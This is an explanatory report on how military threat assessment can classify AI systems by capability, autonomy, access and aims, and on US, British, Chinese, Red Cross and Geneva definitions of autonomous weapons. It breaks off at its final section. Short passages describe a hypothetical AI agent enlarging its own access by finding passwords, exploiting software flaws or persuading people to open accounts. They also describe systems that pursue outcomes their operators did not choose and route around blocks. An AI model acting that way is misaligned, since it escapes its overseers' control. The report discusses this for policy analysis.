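# Classifying AI systems by capability and autonomy in military threat assessment

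## What a threat assessment asks about an AI system

In threat assessment, military and intelligence analysts judge who could do harm, by what means, and how likely they are to try. Analysts developed it for hostile states and later extended it to terrorist groups. A newer case is the claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could take control of weapons, either by using weapons it already operates in ways their owners don't want or by breaking into weapons that belong to someone else.

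*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes a long-running concern among AI safety researchers that more capable systems could do extreme harm if people fail to control them or align them with human values. It adds that popular fiction has spread some wrong ideas about what those researchers fear. The discussion has often centred on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can pursue many kinds of goals in many settings at least as well as a person. Much of the AI that armed forces have adopted is far more limited. In the first Gulf War, for example, US forces planned transport and supply with a program called DART, which could not have seized a missile battery. The concern is more plausible for a system that can write software, find its way around an unfamiliar computer network and keep working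 towards a goal for hours. People call both kinds of system "AI", so the plausibility of the concern cannot be judged until someone specifies which kind it is about.

### Basic vocabulary

Automation means that a machine does a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without further human decisions. There is no sharp line between the two, and Maas and colleagues place weapons along a spectrum from automatic through automated to autonomous. Autonomy does not require much intelligence. During the Second World War, navies fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship without guidance from the crew after launch. US policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

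Machine learning is a way of making software by running a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit a body of examples or earn a high score. Programmers do not write out the rules for the task. A language model is a machine-learning system trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next; with further training it can answer questions, follow instructions and write computer code. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. Developers commonly build one by putting a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command; other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action.

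A weapon system is a weapon together with the equipment, software and people needed to use it. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Both terms matter to the claim about seizure because an intruder can control one part of a weapon system or kill chain without controlling the rest. For example, an intruder who corrupts a radar picture has interfered with the finding step and may mislead the people responsible for later steps, but still cannot launch a weapon.

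### Capability, intent and opportunity

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer reduced the assessment of a hostile state to one line:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the formula used in defence circles today to Singer's paper on Cold War disarmament. The formula multiplies two factors, so the result is zero if either factor is zero. In principle, a government could therefore stop feeling threatened if its rival lost either its weapons or its hostility. Singer proposed handing the weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the rival's hostility changed instead. When the Soviet Union fell, the perceived threat disappeared, although the weapons remained.

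Analysts considered both capabilities and intentions before the formula existed. In 1950 the US Central Intelligence Agency issued an estimate titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*, and the practice lasted. In 1998 the political scientist Richard Betts pointed out that British and French submarines could destroy several dozen American cities, but that US warning officers spent no time worrying about it because neither country intended to do so. Libya and Iran were the opposite case at the time. Betts saw reason to fear that they might attempt a nuclear attack if they could, but no reason yet to think that they could.

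The word "estimated" matters in Singer's line because analysts can count some capabilities directly, such as aircraft, missiles and trained crews, but must infer what they cannot see. In the late 1950s, US analysts judged the size of the Soviet missile force partly from activity at test ranges, the launch of the Sputnik satellite and the boasts of Soviet leaders. Even an accurate count can mislead, because a country may own weapons it cannot use well. Sherman Kent, a founder of US intelligence analysis, complained that analysts used the word "capability" indiscriminately for a feasible course of action, for raw strength and for a talent. Analysts can easily make the same mistake with AI by treating a high score on a programming test (a talent) as the ability to break into a defended network (a course of action).

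Intent is usually harder to assess than capability because analysts can't observe it directly and must infer it from what leaders say and do. An article in War on the Rocks, a security outlet, describes how hard it is to weigh a public statement against material capabilities and past behaviour when leaders have strong reasons to bluff. Singer noticed that each side tends to read the other's weapons as evidence of hostile intent. If so, the estimates of capability and intent are not independent, and a single observation can raise both.

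Later writers added a third factor. The *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, which the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) produced for teams that clear improvised bombs, links intent and capability with opportunity. Opportunity means a time and place in which the attacker can reach the target, so it depends on both attacker and target. Williams (2009), in *Terrorist Threat Analysis*, instead multiplies capability and intent by an adversary's authority to attack a specific target in a particular way, and other versions use the target's vulnerability. This variation suggests that the formula is a checklist, even though it is written as a multiplication.

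### Why the product is not a measurement

Some assessors score threats numerically. A report for the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, T2COM (2025), scores states and armed groups from 0 to 10 on their will to attack the US homeland and from 0 to 10 on their capability to do so, then ranks them by the product of the two scores, which can be at most 100.

An invented example shows how much such a ranking can depend on the scale. If one group scores 9 for will and 2 for capability, and another scores 4 for each, multiplying the scores gives 18 and 16, so the first group ranks higher. A second assessor might agree about which group is stronger and which is keener, but give the first group 1 for capability instead of 2. The results would then be 9 and 16, and the second group would rank higher even though neither group had changed. In its lexicon of risk terms, the US Department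 of Homeland Security (DHS 2010) calls methods of this kind semi-quantitative and warns that their results cannot be compared with those of other methods.

Correlation between will and capability causes a more serious problem. Suppose analysts think one group has either 10 for both or 0 for both, with even odds. They think a second group has 10 for one and 0 for the other, also with even odds. Each group averages 5 for will and 5 for capability, so multiplying the averages gives both groups a score of 25. But if analysts multiply will by capability in each possible case and then average the results, the first group gets 50 and the second gets 0. The score of 25 doesn't reflect whether will and capability occur together, which is the difference between the two groups.

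US agencies have set priorities against terrorism using a related formula, risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence, which has been criticised for similar reasons. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argues that the formula's limitations can undermine decisions about where to spend money on defence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite Cox's work in warning that the pitfalls of such tools are sometimes minor and sometimes serious enough to invalidate the results. Whitfield, Buehring and Bassett report in *GRiP* that security advisers at the department objected in 2010 to assigning a risk of zero. A multiplying formula does this whenever one factor is scored as zero, which often means only that analysts haven't found anything yet.

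Multiplication is sound when the numbers are probabilities and the analyst has stated how they depend on each other. DHS gives an example in which guards fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails with probability 0.3. If the failures are independent, an attempted attack succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. If an intruder bribes a guard to switch off the equipment, the failures are no longer independent and the 3% figure no longer holds. Nobody has a long record of attempts from which to estimate such probabilities for AI systems. Singer's formula is still useful for these systems because analysts who apply it must explain why a system would do something as well as show that it could.

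### Threats and hazards

A threat, as the term is used here, is directed at something, whereas a hazard can do harm without being directed at anything. The DHS lexicon makes this distinction, though its formal definition of "threat" is broader and includes natural events. A badly maintained fuel tank and a missile-defence program with a fault that makes it mistake an airliner for a missile are both hazards.

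Deliberate threats differ in practice from natural hazards such as tornadoes because people change their behaviour in response to protective measures. DHS therefore uses the term "adaptive risk" for dangers that people cause on purpose. For example, barriers around one government building may lead an attacker to target the building next door.

AI fits this scheme awkwardly because DHS defines intent as a state of mind or a desire to achieve an objective, and a military analyst cannot settle whether any AI system has states of mind. The analyst can plan without an answer by assessing whether a system's behaviour steers towards an outcome and finds a new route when someone closes the old one. A chess program, for example, needs no ill will to find another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. An AI system that behaves this way against the wishes of the people responsible for it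 calls for the precautions one would take against an adversary.

An AI system can be a threat without having a hostile aim. Maas and colleagues point to machine-learning systems that reach their designers' goals in unintended and sometimes hazardous ways. Often the aim belongs to whoever is using the system. When a hostile government uses an AI system to find weaknesses in an air-defence network, the government is the threat and the AI system is part of its capability. Reports that "AI attacked" a target tend to obscure the source of the threat, but the remedy depends on it: testing and repair for a fault, deterrence for a government, and containment for a system that pursues an outcome its operators did not choose.

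Planners who are uncertain about an AI system's aims may be tempted to leave the question out and prepare for the worst. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that nobody can know the exact course of AI development, so national security leaders should be ready to adapt their plans to disruptive events. This is reasonable advice about contingency planning, but it isn't evidence that the worst case is likely.

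### Four questions

Singer could treat capability as one quantity because a state that owns missiles normally has the skill, permission and equipment to fire them. With an AI system, different parties control these: a developer trains the skill, an operator decides how much the system may do without approval, and an administrator issues the passwords. Assessors of an AI system therefore have to split Singer's first factor into capability, autonomy and access, and consider aims in place of intent. Access also covers much of what other writers call opportunity.

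Three systems give very different answers.

| Question | Ship's defensive gun | Image classifier | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can it do, and how well? | Track and shoot at incoming missiles at short range | Label what a picture shows, such as a truck or a tank | Write software, look up information, operate programs and plan, across many subjects |
| Autonomy: what does it do without a further human decision? | In automatic mode, selects a target and fires | Produces a label | Anything from a single step to many hours of work, depending on its settings |
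| Access: what can it act through? | One gun, with its radar and ammunition | Nothing beyond its own output | The accounts, files and machines that people connect to it |
| Aims: what does its behaviour steer towards? | Destroying objects that match preset criteria | Matching the labels in its training examples | The goal in its instructions, along with any tendencies left over from training |

Of the three systems, only the gun is armed. Maas and colleagues call such guns fully autonomous and note that dozens of countries have used them for years as a last defence against missiles. But the gun is unlikely to seize anything, because it has no means of taking over a second gun, let alone another ship, and no behaviour that tends that way. It is dangerous as a hazard. For example, it could fire on a friendly aircraft that matches its criteria.

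The threat posed by the classifier depends more on how it is used than on its software. In a photo archive, a wrong label is a nuisance, but the same program may contribute to a death if an officer relies on its labels to choose targets. If engineers then connect the labels directly to a launcher and remove the officer, the weapon system as a whole becomes highly autonomous, although the classifier still only labels pictures. An analyst therefore has to state whether the assessment covers the classifier or the whole weapon system.

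The agent has by far the broadest capability, but it cannot reach any weapon from a computer with no outside connection. Requiring an operator's approval for every command lowers its autonomy without reducing its capability. Giving it a password for the network that updates a drone fleet immediately changes its access, but not its capability, autonomy or aims.

Unlike a gun, an AI agent can sometimes use its capabilities to increase its own access over time. An agent that is good at computing may find a password in a file, exploit a flaw in a program or persuade a person to open an account for it. An inventory of its connections may therefore be out of date within a day.

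## How the United States defines autonomy in weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal rule of the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved a rewrite, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds the armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons, but it is not a law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The Pentagon had published none by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version and, as far as outsiders can tell, the one in force.

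### Who selects the target

The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

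All of these definitions depend on target selection, which the directive defines as identifying a target or group of targets for engagement. A system can notice a vehicle, recognise it as a tank and follow it down a road without selecting it. Selection happens when a person or machine picks the tank for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

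A specific target group is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, and not a general type, such as one model of tank. Without that limit, an officer could "select" every T-72 tank in a province, launch a hundred drones to look for them and still call the drones semi-autonomous.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that these definitions are based on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. A drone that can recognise camouflaged vehicles and plan its own route through a forest is semi-autonomous if it has to wait for a person to choose the target. A turret that fires at anything warm is autonomous, even if its software is simple. One advantage of this test is that it remains usable as technology advances, while the meaning of "AI" changes. Gregory Allen observes in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old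 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2022) that people once called the chess computer Deep Blue "AI" and now call its stronger successors software. However, threat assessors can't use the test to determine what else a machine could do.

The categories also overlap, because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Noah Tan gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each target. Such a drone could fit both definitions. The directive's approval rules partly resolve this by treating a weapon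 as autonomous if it is meant to work autonomously in any mode, and by forbidding commanders to switch a semi-autonomous weapon to autonomous use without approval. But an analyst assessing a foreign drone can't rely on its owner to follow such rules, and should record what the drone can do separately from how its owner currently uses it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers describe the same distinctions by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive's categories.

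| Category | Loop term | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | Selects each target or specific target group |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | Monitors the weapon and can halt an engagement |
| Autonomous without such supervision | Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, which then selects and engages targets |

The match is only approximate. An operator who selects a formation of thirty tanks makes one decision, which a swarm of drones may carry out as thirty engagements, whereas people usually take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves every engagement. A person in the loop also can't always stop an attack. A pilot who has fired a homing missile at a chosen ship may be unable to call it back, while a sailor who only supervises an automatic gun can switch it off.

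The directive defines weapons that select their own targets and sets out a procedure for approving them. It does not require a human in the loop, although senior officials have repeatedly said that it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said something similar about lethal attacks on people. Allen replied that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement. The mistake has persisted since the directive was rewritten in 2023. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published after Trump ordered the update, cites a Defense Department official who said that, according to the directive, an operator has "always been in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous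 systems.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control. On that reading, a commander could meet the standard by studying a stretch of sea, concluding that no civilian ship will enter it in the next hour, and releasing a weapon that finds its own targets there. The weapon would also have to stay within the time and area the commander intended, and break off the attack or request further instructions if it could not.

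### Senior review and its exemptions

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons go through testing and legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three of the department's most senior officials. The department added a flow chart in 2023 to help programme managers work out which ones, and its questions come down to these:

1. Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or is it close enough to one that has already passed a senior review?
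2. Is it an operator-supervised system that attacks materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) in order to defend an installation or a crewed platform against attacks that are very fast or very numerous?
3. Is it an operator-supervised system that attacks materiel in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against materiel?

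If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon needs no new senior review and goes through the ordinary approval process. If every answer is no, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

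The reviewers check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and resists tampering. They also check the plans for realistic tests and, later, the test results. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment can require it to repeat the review from the beginning.

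The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but another part of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Through its annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress now requires the department to notify the defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and give its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

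The 2023 rewrite also widened the exemptions. It added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so a robot boat can carry an automatic gun to protect itself without a senior review if an operator supervises the gun. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not select targets on their own if they lost communications. The 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't repeat that condition. Advocates and experts told the news site Breaking Defense that the rewrite clarified the policy without adding major limits.

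It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is, because there is no public record of a weapon going through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have done so, and reports that a defence official refused to discuss individual systems in January 2023. The absence of applicants, which Allen took as proof of the procedure's rigour, is weak proof because the same record would result if the services had built nothing that needed review or had kept their new weapons inside the exemptions.

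### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand (for example by laser or wire), or systems that are not weapon systems. Other rules may still govern them. The main US policy on autonomous weapons therefore excludes mines, even though a mine detonates without any human decision at the time.

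The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters most for the claim that an AI could seize weapons. An agent that breaks into a foreign air-defence network, or tries passwords on a drone control station, is not an autonomous weapon system under this policy, even if it makes every decision itself, and the senior review doesn't apply to it. The exclusion of systems that are not weapon systems is nearly as important, because it leaves out a general-purpose language model running on a military network until someone makes it part of a weapon system.

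The directive covers the weapons that such an intruder might attack. Designers must protect them against cyberattacks and tampering, in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. The 2012 version referred more bluntly to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". These duties apply whether the intruder is a foreign officer or software.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a pilot fires a missile at a ship that is beyond the range of the missile's own sensor. The missile flies to the ship's expected position, switches on its seeker, locks on to a ship and hits it. Nobody intervenes after launch, and in a mechanical sense the seeker picks the object it strikes. The directive still classes such lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous, provided that the pilot has selected a particular ship and that procedures make it likely that only this ship will be in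 the seeker's view when it switches on. If the pilot instead fires the same missile into a strait to hit whatever warship it finds, the use is autonomous. The hardware and software are identical in both cases, so an analyst could not classify the missile by taking it apart.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends US warships, and Patriot, a ground-based missile system for use against aircraft and missiles, both have automatic modes. In automatic mode, Phalanx selects and fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, so it is autonomous. The crew can stop it, so it is operator-supervised, with a human on the loop. It also attacks materiel and defends a crewed ship against fast attacks, so it fits an exemption from senior review.

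The result is the same for a supervised Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles. It is less clear if the battery fires at a crewed aircraft. The 2012 exemption ruled out selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 exemption covers only materiel targets, but neither explains how to treat equipment with people inside it.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. According to Allen, it can circle for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals that match a stored library, before diving at the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of signal, but "enemy radars in this area" is a class of targets and not a specific target group, so the Harpy selects its own targets and counts as autonomous. If operators cannot call off an attack, they are out of the loop. A US version would need senior review because the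 weapon destroys things and isn't defending a base or a vessel. The Harpy dates from around the early 1990s and doesn't depend on machine learning, which makes it a good example of high autonomy with narrow capability.

The last case is software that ranks possible targets for an officer, who approves each one within a few seconds. If the software only produces a list, the department can treat it as not being a weapon system, and the directive doesn't apply. If it belongs to a weapon system, that system is semi-autonomous, because the definition allows a machine to point out potential targets as long as the operator keeps control of selection. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision. It does require an interface that lets operators make informed decisions, and a reviewer could argue that nobody can make one in a few seconds. But the formal category doesn't depend on how long or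 how carefully the officer reviews each target.

Reports from the 2026 war in Iran suggest how quickly officers may have to give such approvals. NOTUS writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers presumably shared the work, and some planning may have been done earlier, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on a target. Early in the war, US forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had listed as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An officer who sees only a label and a score is unlikely to catch such an error.

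### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum contains no new definition of an autonomous weapon. It calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The department must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress might learn of a new version before the public does.

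Analysts disagree about how much US policy should change. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the policy still focuses on the drone or missile, while the important choices increasingly happen in the software that commands it. Such software can combine sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, whether built into a munition or running as software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

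The proposal would make it harder to exempt command software because it carries no explosives. Bondar and Mande write that the directive would then apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, but their definition is narrower than that. It leaves out target-ranking software if an officer has to approve its choices, because such software can lead to a kill but does not engage anything without further intervention.

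Tan argues for a narrower revision, in which the department would keep its categories and clarify how they apply. He imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the current text does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If the drones have followed each tank since the officer chose the formation, the choice arguably still holds. If they have to search the area again, they are looking for a type of target rather than a specific target group. A sentence or two added to the text could settle the question.

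The 2023 text already excludes general classes, so very broad targets such as "any armored vehicle" are not a grey area, as Tan suggests they might be. Tan also wants the department to say where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action belong, which is harder because the existing categories have no obvious place for them.

Congress has taken up the same question in the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's version would extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, including software for planning operations and developing targets. The directive would then cover the target-ranking program. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the extension would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and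 Planning*).

The draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let people intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The department would have to log failures and near misses. The draft bars AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it largely accepts lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

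Most of this language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced bills of their own. Gillibrand's would also have banned the use of AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, a ban the committee's draft does not include. None of these provisions had become law by early December 2026. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate had not yet settled their differences over the wider bill at that time.

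### The dispute over "fully autonomous weapons"

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms, including whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. NSPM-11, a memorandum issued in June, favours the government in such disputes. It requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Under these rules, a developer that saw its model misbehaving in military use could not shut it off on its own authority.

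"Fully autonomous weapon", the phrase at the centre of the dispute, is not one of the directive's defined terms. The Congressional Research Service treats "full autonomy" as another name for a human out of the loop. A ban in that sense would cover a Harpy that nobody can recall, but not a Phalanx gun with a sailor standing by to stop it. If the phrase instead means any autonomous weapon system as the directive defines one, a ban would also cover the Phalanx, a kind of defence that navies have relied on for decades.

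Specialists also use the term "autonomy" inconsistently. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but in the same article they call Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous. Tan repeats reports that the V2U can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator.

Neither meaning covers what Claude reportedly did in Iran, which was to help plan 1,000 attacks in a day. If officers approved the targets, however quickly, Claude was not acting as a fully autonomous weapon. A company that wanted to keep its model out of that work would need a contract that explicitly excluded target selection and planning.

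## How other governments and international bodies draw the line

Most of the international argument over these definitions takes place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has 128 member states, and its protocols restrict weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, made up of national delegations, has discussed what diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

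Directive 3000.09 applies only to American weapons. A treaty definition would determine which weapons other countries have to limit or give up, so governments argue over individual words.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The person doesn't choose the specific target and may not know exactly when or where the strike will happen.

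The ICRC's definition is close to the US one but covers more simple weapons. A weapon doesn't need to learn or plan to meet it, and the ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive excludes them.

The ICRC wants to ban only some of the autonomous weapons that its definition covers. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban on those that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not put civilians and surrendering or wounded soldiers at serious risk. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit would rule out targets such as a bus carrying soldiers, which, unlike a tank, may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon finds it.

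### The British test of understanding

The United Kingdom once set a far more demanding standard for autonomy. Its 2017 military doctrine on uncrewed aircraft required an autonomous system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The system would combine this with its perception of its surroundings, then choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. The doctrine classed machines that follow preset rules as automated.

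Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop the enemy from crossing a river. An automated drone needs someone to specify which bridge to watch and what counts as an enemy vehicle. A drone that met the British test would work out for itself that the enemy might use a ford upstream.

Under this test, a system must be highly capable to count as autonomous. According to the doctrine, no weapon met the test and none was likely to soon, so the government could oppose "fully autonomous weapons" without giving up any weapons it already had. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI criticised the definition for differing from those of most other governments.

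Some AI systems can now do part of what the doctrine described. An agent built on a language model can turn a one-sentence goal into a plan and revise the plan when a step fails. But people disagree about whether this counts as understanding, and a weapons inspector could not resolve the disagreement by examining the system.

British policy has since moved away from this test. In a 2022 statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without meaningful, context-appropriate human involvement. When another Lords committee asked in 2023 for a working definition of an autonomous weapon, the government declined to adopt one. The policy now depends on people's involvement with the weapon, and officials judge how much is enough.

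### China's five marks

China listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks. In a 2022 paper, it used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and said states should prohibit them. Weapons it called "acceptable" may be highly autonomous as long as people keep control and can suspend them at any time.

The first item on the list is lethality, meaning that the weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. A radio jammer is not lethal in this sense, and neither is an AI agent on an office computer, even one trying to hack into a missile battery.

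The next characteristic is autonomy, which the Chinese papers define as the absence of human intervention and control throughout the task. This is stricter than the US definition, under which a supervised Phalanx gun counts as autonomous. The gun probably doesn't meet the Chinese definition, because a sailor can switch it off.

A weapon also has to be impossible to terminate once it has started. An artillery shell has this property, but only for the minute or so it is in the air. The property is much more worrying in a machine that can keep going for weeks and choose new targets.

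Indiscriminate effect means the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a state that accepts a ban on such a weapon gives up nothing it could lawfully use. Few commanders would want one, since it could attack their own troops.

The last mark is evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected. Weapons that use machine learning don't necessarily do this, because engineers can train and test the software, then lock it before anyone uses the weapon. If the software keeps changing in the field, the test results may soon no longer apply.

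Evolution and impossibility of termination both concern loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Neither affects whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the US definition. The directive deals with them through its design rules and repeat reviews, but a repeat review depends on somebody noticing that the weapon has changed.

### The Geneva text of 2026

From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group adopted its final report, with a revised definition in paragraph 25, on 4 September 2026.

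Before the adoption, the chair read an interpretation of the paragraph into the record. According to the United Nations' automated speech-recognition transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function.

The paragraph contains an exclusion much like the American one. It leaves out a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair's example was a particular formation that those people had identified. The exclusion doesn't apply if they give the weapon only a class of targets and it chooses among them.

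Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 shows how the exclusion could work. Ukraine sent 117 drones against Russian airbases. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* reports that people chose the targets, but that a drone that had locked on could finish its attack even if jamming cut off its operator. If each operator had picked out a particular bomber, the exclusion would apply to these drones, even though they could fly the last stretch alone.

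The exclusion fits poorly with the chair's emphasis on capability. A drone that can hunt by itself has the same capability on every flight, yet it appears to fall outside the definition when an officer assigns it one particular tank and inside it when the officer assigns it any tank in the valley.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegations spent much of the final week on this boundary. One proposal would have excluded a weapon from the definition only if people had also determined the moment of engagement. China objected that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that nobody can know in advance exactly when one will go off. The change would therefore have brought many weapons that China considers non-autonomous into the definition. Israel argued that the important human judgment is the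 choice of target, whatever the timing. Norway wanted people to have determined the circumstances of the engagement as well, and Singapore replied that nobody can determine the weather or what an enemy will do.

States also disagreed about whether to add "with lethal force" to the definition. Israel and Greece supported the phrase. Belgium warned that it could exclude weapons that are not inherently lethal, such as cyber weapons. A definition that included cyber weapons would be broader than the US directive's, but it would not obviously cover a general-purpose agent that nobody had built or used as a weapon.

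The report deals with loss of control mainly in the rules that follow the definition. According to the ICRC, the July draft prohibited the use of systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and called for systems to be predictable and reliable. In September the chair told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that the adopted text requires human judgment and control, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. His remarks appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

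None of this is legally binding yet. Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced late deletions and, in some cases, fundamental changes.

### Two weapons under each definition

Two examples show the differences. One is a radar-hunting loitering munition like the Israeli Harpy, assuming that nobody can recall it after launch and that its software doesn't change in flight.

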